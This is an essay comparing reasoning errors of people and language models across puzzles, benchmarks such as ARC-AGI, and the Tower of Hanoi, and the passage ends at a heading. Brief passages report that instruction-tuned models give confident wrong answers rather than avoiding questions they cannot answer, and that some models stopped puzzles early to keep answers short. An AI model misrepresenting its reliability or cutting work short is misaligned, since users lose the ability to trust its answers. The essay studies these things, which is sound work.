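Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of three kinds and gave them to 985 people in the UK and five language models, including GPT-3.5. In the simplest kind, the task was to complete a sentence such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are…". People and models did well on these, even when a false premise meant the right answer was that puddles are bigger than seas. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable.

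For the selection task, the researchers compared realistic rules, such as that skydivers must have a parachute, with arbitrary ones, such as that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Both the models and the people had to choose exactly two cards. The five models did better on the realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of them. They were also generally more accurate than the people, who did no better overall than random guessing. That is less surprising given that even academic mathematicians had scored below 50% on an arbitrary version in earlier research.

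Those models are now years old. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection task with newer, openly available models, including several reasoning models. It compared arbitrary rules with rules about what people must do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". An answer counted as correct only if the model chose both correct cards and no others.

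| Model | "Must" rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 68% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |

Every model did better on the "must" rules than on the arbitrary ones. The better reasoning models were nearly perfect on the "must" rules and scored 30 to 40 points lower on the arbitrary ones. That is still far above people, who usually solve fewer than 10% of arbitrary versions, so the content effect remained even at much higher accuracy.

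Matching bias, another human habit, seems to be disappearing in AI models. People tend to choose the cards a rule mentions, whatever its logic. For the rule "if the number is prime, then the letter is lowercase", they pick a prime number and a lowercase letter. The lowercase letter is wrong, but it becomes right if the rule ends in "*not* lowercase", so adding a negation can make the puzzle easier. GPT-OSS-20B showed this effect on the "must" rules. It chose the card that could break the second half of the rule 55% of the time when neither half contained a negation and 95% of the time when only the second half did.

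GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, chose that card 95% of the time on arbitrary rules, whether or not the rule's second half contained a negation. Most of its remaining errors came from turning over extra cards, perhaps because it treated the rule as running in both directions. People also make this mistake, and it is hard to correct. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the later published version of Lampinen and colleagues' paper, notes that Wason warned participants against it with examples and explanations, and very few then gave the right answer.

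Recent work also finds belief bias in models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that the bias extends beyond syllogisms to other forms of logical argument. SemEval, a series of competitions for language researchers, included a task on belief bias in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that the task's 960 syllogisms were balanced for validity and believability, and that a system lost points if its accuracy depended on believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry, reports a strong content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a very small model. These findings don't establish that the leading commercial models of late 2026 still have the bias.

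### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10,

so x is five cents.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski used 150 new questions with tempting wrong answers. A third resembled the bat-and-ball problem. Others involved doubling. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it fills half the cave on day 59, not day 30. People answered 38% correctly and gave the tempting answer 55% of the time.

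As OpenAI's early models grew, their mistakes became more like human ones. The first GPT model gave answers such as "a lot". GPT-3-davinci-003, a much larger model from 2022, gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time and was right only 5% of the time. But GPT-4 was right 96% of the time and never gave the tempting answer.

Writing out the steps accounts for only part of this improvement, because GPT-4 was still right 88% of the time when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer without explaining. Practice with similar questions is another possible cause. When the researchers showed GPT-3-davinci-003 thirty solved examples, its accuracy on questions like the bat and ball rose from 0% to about 78%. Subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result solves all of these questions, so a model can learn to answer them correctly without learning to notice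 trick questions in general.

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that an AI system called Jev, given the same 150 questions in multiple-choice form, chose the correct answer 99% of the time and the tempting one 1% of the time. It also scored 96% on twin questions for which the tempting answer was right, so it wasn't simply avoiding whatever looked obvious. The result is less impressive than it seems, because checking four given answers is easier than finding one, and the questions had been public for years.

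Current models still make a related mistake, accepting a false premise in a question, and so do people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this type, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, and people gave the tempting answer 64% of the time. Some of the models' failures on Humanity's First Exam are of this kind.

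### Practised methods

People can also fail a simple problem because they have learned to solve harder ones. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. In one problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure out 100 units. The solution is to fill B, then pour out enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The next several problems have the same solution, B − A − 2C.

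People then get a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The long method they practised works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. About four in five of them used the long method, while hardly anyone who had skipped the practice problems did. A later problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25. The long method gives 42, but 28 − 3 works. Nearly two-thirds of the practised group failed to solve it, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

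This is the closest human parallel to Bhatia's model, which could solve sliding-tile puzzles from random positions but not from positions one move from solved. In both cases, almost all the training problems needed a longer solution.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested models for this habit directly, but its evidence is less convincing. It gave mathematical problems to GPT-4o and two Llama models and concluded that they showed the effect, because they needed several steps where people need one. Taking more steps isn't the same as sticking with a method just practised, as Luchins's participants did. The worked examples in the prompts also improved the models' accuracy without changing the number of steps.

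### How old is the captain?

Around 1980, mathematics educators in Grenoble told 97 young schoolchildren that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked them how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an answer from the numbers, such as 26 + 10 = 36.

The psychologist Kurt Reusser described a child working on a similar problem, which asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. The child rejected 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120 as too old, then divided and settled on 25. The child used knowledge of how long people live to choose between calculations, but not to question whether the problem made sense. This is probably because school problems nearly always have an answer, and students can nearly always find it by combining the numbers.

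Models make the same mistake. *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) altered 1,319 school arithmetic problems in eight ways, one of which was to remove a fact needed for the answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The altered version leaves out the 16, so the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. Removing a needed fact was one of the changes that lowered models' accuracy most. Newer models still have trouble with impossible requests, as the SaliTrap results from 2026 show.

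Irrelevant numbers also mislead children in problems that do have an answer. In 1984 Denise Muth reported that unnecessary information made sixth-grade pupils less accurate at word problems. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and $5 for every 30 minutes of housecleaning, and yesterday she did only 50 minutes of babysitting. She earned $10, but a pupil who has learned to use every number will include the cleaning rate and get it wrong.

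### How people do on tests built for models

Most of the evidence so far comes from puzzles that psychologists chose because people get them wrong, so a fairer comparison would also include how people do on questions that researchers chose because models fail them.

On the car wash question, 71.5% of about 10,000 people correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich, who reported the result for Opper, had expected a much higher figure and described the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think". Some may not have read the question, so the figure could understate what people can do.

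How much carelessness would it take? Suppose a share g of participants click at random, and the rest are right with probability a. The expected score is

(1 − g) × a + g/2.

If everyone who read the question got it right, 57% of participants would have to have clicked at random to bring the score down to 71.5%. If a quarter clicked at random, which is already a lot, the others were right only 79% of the time. So carelessness could explain much of the error rate, but probably not all of it.

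People who read the question may still have answered too quickly. Lampinen and colleagues found that participants who took longer on the selection task were more accurate. The slowest 15%, who spent over 80 seconds, did better than chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. People who are good at logic may also take more time, so this doesn't prove that slowing down would help everyone. A bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer made no significant difference, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the main problem.

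People did much better on altered arithmetic. In the GSM-Plus study, they solved 96.8% of the original problems and 98.8% of the altered ones, while GPT-4's score fell from 93.3% to 85.6%. All the participants had degrees and had passed a qualifying exam, so the result is weak evidence of how schoolchildren would do.

The human figures are also slightly inconsistent. If people missed 3.2% of the originals and 1.2% of the altered versions, they must have solved both problems in at least 95.5% of pairs, but Li and colleagues give 92.1%. The numbers may come from different samples. Even so, there is no sign that rewording a sum or changing its numbers makes it harder for educated adults, so this kind of brittleness, where it occurs in models, isn't a human failing. The mistakes with pictures aren't a human failing either, since people correctly answered 93% of Elorian's questions about images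 and video.

People's mistakes are therefore most like AI's when a familiar answer or method competes with what the problem requires. There is little resemblance when the difficulty comes from visual perception or from rewording that doesn't change the problem.

### Copied errors or useful expectations?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the shared content effects. Models may have copied people's bad inferences from the text people wrote. Or people and models may both rely on prior knowledge because it usually helps, in which case any reasoner that isn't perfect at logic would show the same effects.

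A simple calculation shows how the second explanation could work. Imagine a reasoner whose check for validity gives the right verdict 80% of the time, in a world where 90% of the arguments with believable conclusions are valid. It meets an argument with a believable conclusion, and its check comes out as "invalid". The probability that the argument is valid anyway is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

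The reasoner should ignore its check and accept the argument. But on a psychologist's test, where only half of such arguments are valid, accepting them all would score 50%, while trusting the check would score 80%. If the check were right 99% of the time, the same calculation would put the chance that the argument is valid at 8%, and the reasoner should trust the check. Content effects should therefore be small on problems a reasoner finds easy, as Lampinen and colleagues found with seas and puddles.

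The copying explanation has some support. People and models tended to find the same individual syllogisms hard, even among syllogisms of the same type. But shared beliefs would produce this pattern too, since models learn from human text which conclusions are believable.

Other evidence counts against copying as the main cause. On the selection task, the models in the original study made fewer matching errors than people did and more often chose a card that was irrelevant to the first half of the rule. Web pages about the bat and ball usually explain the right answer, so a model that copied them should have done better than GPT-3 did. The models that said five-legged dogs had four legs weren't repeating a human mistake, because people given two seconds to look rarely made it. Bhatia's puzzle model learned only from correct solutions that a program had produced, and it still failed the easiest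 boards.

Research on how models work internally also fits the second explanation better. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* cites 2025 work by Kim and colleagues, who found that language models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world. A model that had merely memorised people's bad inferences wouldn't need such a mechanism. The finding doesn't settle where the bias came from, though, because a model could learn sound logic from some texts and bad inferences from others.

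Lampinen and colleagues propose changing what models learn from to find out which features of the training produce the effect. For example, one could train a model on text that contains ordinary facts about the world but no faulty arguments. If the model still preferred believable conclusions, copying such arguments couldn't be the reason.

If the second explanation is right, models' lack of knowledge about the world doesn't explain belief bias well. A reasoner with no beliefs about students or essays would have no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other. With more experience of the world, a reasoner would have more accurate beliefs, but it wouldn't learn when to set them aside.

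## Where do human and machine reasoning part?

People also fall for trick questions and stick to familiar methods, so a wrong answer to an easy question doesn't distinguish machine reasoning from human reasoning. Researchers have instead looked for differences in whether success on one problem predicts success on another, how well a reasoner learns an unfamiliar system, whether it notices its own mistakes, and whether many reasoners make the same mistakes.

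### What one success tells you about the next

Someone who can answer a college physics question can almost certainly do school arithmetic. People make such inferences about each other all the time, and about language models too.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these inferences with a survey. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task.

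People's inferences from one of a model's answers to how it would do on another question were often wrong. Llama-2-70B correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, which made people more confident that it could work out a sum with single-digit numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of three football teammates who swapped positions, but failed a nearly identical question about the same players.

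A more capable model can therefore be worse to rely on. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users learn to give it nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its users see it solve a hard problem, assume it can do all of mathematics, and get wrong answers that users of the weaker model never get.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. Let y be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let b be the probability of a right answer that a person expects. The score for one question, before rescaling, is

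y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where a larger α gives more weight to the questions the model gets wrong. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score. With α = 99, which suits somebody who will use a model only if they are at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scores with α = 99 ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca-7B, a small model. At that weight, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the wrong answers, so people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. Also, b is itself an estimate from a statistical model fitted to the survey. The results show that people's expectations were a poor guide to all eight models, but are only slight evidence that they were poorer for the best one.

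In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. For each question, they estimated how many people would expect to fail. Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too.

But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and still got easy ones wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn about questions like "Add 3913 and 92", where a user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers has no reason to check the answer.

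None of those models used the long written reasoning that is now common. The best models of late 2026 make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but the remaining mistakes are still hard to predict, because a leading model that fails one version of a problem on Humanity's First Exam usually solves the other three. Less consistent models can also get different results when they repeat the same task. In *Beyond accuracy*, twelve models each did a medical assessment task three times, and several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another.

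So surprising errors have decreased more in number than in how surprising they are. Grounding doesn't explain why they surprise us, since errors on sums and anagrams do too. A more likely reason is that people build harder skills on easier ones, so when a person has a hard skill, that is good evidence they have the easier ones. In a model like Bhatia's, the easy case may have been rarer in training than the hard one.

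### Letters in an unfamiliar order

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most problems of this type, and took this as a sign that the model could reason by analogy.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West's *Response* (2023) therefore used a made-up alphabet that starts x, y, l, k, w, b, f. Here w comes after k, so the same rule turns "x y l k" into "x y l w". Someone who understands the rule should be able to apply it to any alphabet.

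Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to about 260 people and three GPT models. Some alphabets had 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabets became less familiar.

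The researchers also used number grids with one blank cell. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 _, the missing number is 5. In one variation they moved the blank to a different cell, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest problems, all alphabets | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with three complications, such as reversed order | 26.0% | 19.5% |
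| Number grid, blank in the last cell | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Number grid, blank in any cell | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Grid of symbols, blank in the last cell | 70.4% | 79.2% |

The most revealing result came from moving the blank. This didn't change the rule or cause people any trouble, but GPT-4's score fell by 33 points. Perhaps a model trained to continue text does best when the missing item comes last. The gap was smaller for letter strings with three complications, mostly because people found them very hard too.

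Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that problems using the scrambled alphabet require counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after f, a solver has to locate f in an unfamiliar list and count from there, which language models of the time did badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. It used the programs only to look up the positions of letters and worked out the rules itself.

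GPT-4's mistakes also looked more human. If "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the puzzle's alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors.

Both sides agree that GPT-4 failed without the programs, but they dispute which part of the task it failed at. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a new alphabet, which suggests they could read the alphabet. But naming one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several letters while also looking for a rule. GPT-4's errors on one type of problem support Webb and colleagues. It got nine of ten wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used a program to measure the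 gap between letters.

For the best models, the dispute is now mostly historical. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models 1,200 problems each in Hodel and West's alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems based on neighbouring letters and 97% of those that skip a letter. People in the earlier study solved 51.5% of the problems that skip a letter. The improvement isn't universal, since GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 59% of the first kind and 29.5% of the second. The alphabet has been public since 2023, which may have helped the models, and the researchers tested no other alphabet.

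### How people "scored" 100% on ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules that take several steps.

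The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, listed a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but no individual is known to have achieved it. Over 400 people tried the tasks, with an average of nine or ten people per task. The foundation kept a task if at least two people solved all or part of it within two attempts. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that an average of 4.8 people solved each of the tasks used to rank models. With at least nine people per task, the average person solved at most 53% of the tasks they tried.

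A panel can easily clear this bar when its members can't. If each of nine people has a 53% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will solve it

1 − 0.47⁹ − 9 × 0.53 × 0.47⁸ = 98.8%

of the time. The 53% may understate what people can do, because participants had 90 minutes in total and earned $5 for each task they solved. It paid to skip the hard ones.

GPT-5.2 reached this level with 52.9%. When a Gemini model later scored 85%, the post's author predicted that no model would ever exceed 95%. According to ARC Prize's published results, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026.

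Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Developers can also generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on the solutions, which leaves it little to work out during the test.

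### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from early 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only things that move, collide, fall or seem to pursue something. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

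The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so trying everything at random earns little. Thinking does not lower the score. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels carry more weight and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it.

For the baseline, the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which again means at least two people beat each one. It reports 145 wins in 342 attempts at the 25 public games, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

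The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so people who got stuck aren't counted. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical person.

In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. The table shows some of the results since then.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
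| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games, so anyone judging them by the puzzles would badly overestimate one of them.

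ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model condensed each game into its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they won. Not long before, models had been weaker at exploring. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), a study of a game about combining elements, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came close to human scores but tried more new combinations that failed than people did.

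GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one turn to the next, but at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the first condition is arguably the fairer comparison with them. The model was still more expensive. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

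*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that weaker agents are held back on these games by perception rather than planning. Its agent cleared 143 of 183 public levels, typically using about a quarter fewer actions than people did on those levels, so it planned well once it understood a game. But giving the agent a briefing and a map raised its score only from 59.4% to 63.5%, with one run in each condition, which is weak support for the argument.

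People, like models, reason better about familiar subjects. They can check whether drinkers in a bar are following the age rule, but most fail when a rule with the same logic is about lettered cards. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore goes too far in suggesting a deeper difference, that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject while human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in this way.

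Within a year, the best models closed the gap with humans in learning a small unfamiliar system, and they did so without bodies. This is strong evidence against the idea that a reasoner needs physical experience to work out how a new environment behaves. But the games are deterministic, nothing happens until the player acts, and every game has a definite goal, none of which is true of learning a new job.

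### Noticing one's own mistakes

A reasoner that can tell when a question is too hard for it can decline to answer. Zhou and colleagues sorted model responses into right, wrong and avoidant, counting refusals, hedges and non-answers as avoidant. As developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, avoidance nearly disappeared, and the newer models gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided.

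Accuracy alone doesn't show this change. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a new one gets 65 right, avoids two and gets 33 wrong. The new model is more accurate, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the old model. The models in the study were also no more likely to avoid hard questions, where they made most of their mistakes.

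In a second experiment, participants judged whether the models' answers were right and often accepted wrong ones. They caught errors fairly reliably only in easy additions and many of the anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly.

Errors on questions with false premises don't clearly distinguish models from people. Many people miss the false premise in the Moses question, and on many SaliTrap questions, models either miss the false premise or detect it but answer as if it were true. Nobody has given people and current models the same set of such questions, so it is unclear which do worse.

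The clearest evidence of a difference comes from longer tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an early, informal trial in which a staff member tried to get AI agents to do three real tasks that require long planning, creativity and taste. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a larger test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand.

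No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

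People are fond of their own work too, so the last finding would be more informative if Epoch's staff had taken the same test. The reliance on first attempts is harder to excuse, because a model can produce a second draft in minutes and a researcher who never looked critically at a first draft wouldn't keep the job for long.

One reason a model can do a task but judge answers to it poorly is that it approves mistakes that come from misconceptions it shares with the model that wrote them. This problem is worst when a model checks its own work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) marked models' exam answers against another model's answers instead of the official key. Each judge overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it made some of the same mistakes. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers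 as wrong wherever its own answers were wrong.

Models do find their mistakes when something else exposes them. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra, given a programming tool, wrote a program that compared its predictions with what the game showed. A research report provides no such signal, since no error appears when its author emphasises the wrong finding.

This makes lack of grounding a more plausible explanation than it was for the car wash question. People learn from contact with the world when their expectations are wrong, and a researcher has had years of such correction. But models trained mostly on tasks with checkable answers would show the same weakness whatever their senses, so we can't tell from the evidence whether the cause is lack of experience or lack of suitable training. The gap has narrowed on tasks with quick, clear feedback but remains wide where quality is a matter of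 judgement.

### Making the same mistakes

Groups of people often do better than their members because different people make different mistakes. Suppose each voter answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If three voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

Suppose each voter is right 80% of the time overall, but all the voters share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 10% of questions. If their other mistakes are independent, adding more voters soon stops improving the group's accuracy.

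| Number of voters | Independent mistakes | Shared misconception on 10% of questions | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 80% |

No number of voters can raise the middle column above 90%. Copies of one model that always repeat the same error are close to the last column, and an obvious way to avoid this is to use models from different companies.

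Kim and colleagues found that this helps less than one would hope. They compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

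Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because good exam questions have a tempting wrong option. Two people who both got the bat-and-ball problem wrong would probably both have answered ten cents. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often people agree when they are wrong, but they cite work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses were much more alike than different people's.

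Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the agreement. If the key is wrong on a question, two good models will agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions would make up a larger share of the supposed errors of more accurate models.

The effect also appeared in a hiring simulation, where the researchers had 20 models rate résumés. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20% received none. Some of these rejections are justified, because sensible employers would also agree that certain applicants are unsuitable. But if the models all underrate an applicant for the same bad reason, every firm will reject that applicant.

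Greater accuracy doesn't seem to have removed this difference. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models from different families got nearly everything right but gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions. Most models also failed the same version of one spatial problem on Humanity's First Exam.

Models that all lack physical experience would make shared mistakes, so the grounding explanation fits the spatial problem. It fits genetics and other exam subjects much less well, because people also learn those mainly from words. Overlapping training text is a simpler explanation for both, but researchers can't confirm it without knowing what each company trained its models on.

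## Do longer reasoning, more training or outside checks fix it?

Because models from different companies share many mistakes, having them vote or check one another removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. Developers can also let a model reason for longer, change its prompt, train it further, or check its answers with something other than a language model, and each of these has raised scores on some test. But a score can rise because the model has seen the questions before or has become more cautious about everything, so a gain is better evidence of improved reasoning if it also appears on a stricter test.

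### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known criticism of longer reasoning is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

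To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves, M(n), is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.

One disk takes one move, two take three, three take seven and four take 15. In general, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and all the models failed on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks, and accuracy fell to near zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less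 reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

A sudden drop isn't in itself evidence of a limit on reasoning. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each move right, however long the puzzle is:

| Disks | Moves | Puzzles solved if 99% of moves are right | Puzzles solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
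| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A constant error rate per move explains only part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop in accuracy between five and eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets 99% of moves right at every size would seem to collapse over that range, because more disks require more moves. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, which requires getting about 99.9% of moves right. At that rate, it would still solve eight disks 77% of the time.

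Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. In another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures by the models.

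That was a clear error, but it doesn't affect the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that one too, although it could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river-crossing puzzles of this size are rarer on the web. If so, the model's success depended on how common a puzzle was in its training data, as it did for Bhatia's sliding-tile model.

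Lawsen also argued that long answers run into the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the moves of 12 disks but not 13. But the collapse came at about eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't have caused it. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. When someone else repeated the test, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but not the wrong moves partway through a solution.

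Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, but Lawsen ran few trials, and the models may have reproduced code from their training data because the Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise. Together with Apple's finding that supplying the procedure didn't help, this suggests that the models could produce the procedure but couldn't carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps. People might also lose their place over 255 moves, but neither paper tested this.

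All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 complete the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require long sequences of well-chosen moves, so their accuracy probably wouldn't collapse at eight disks.

### When more reasoning helps

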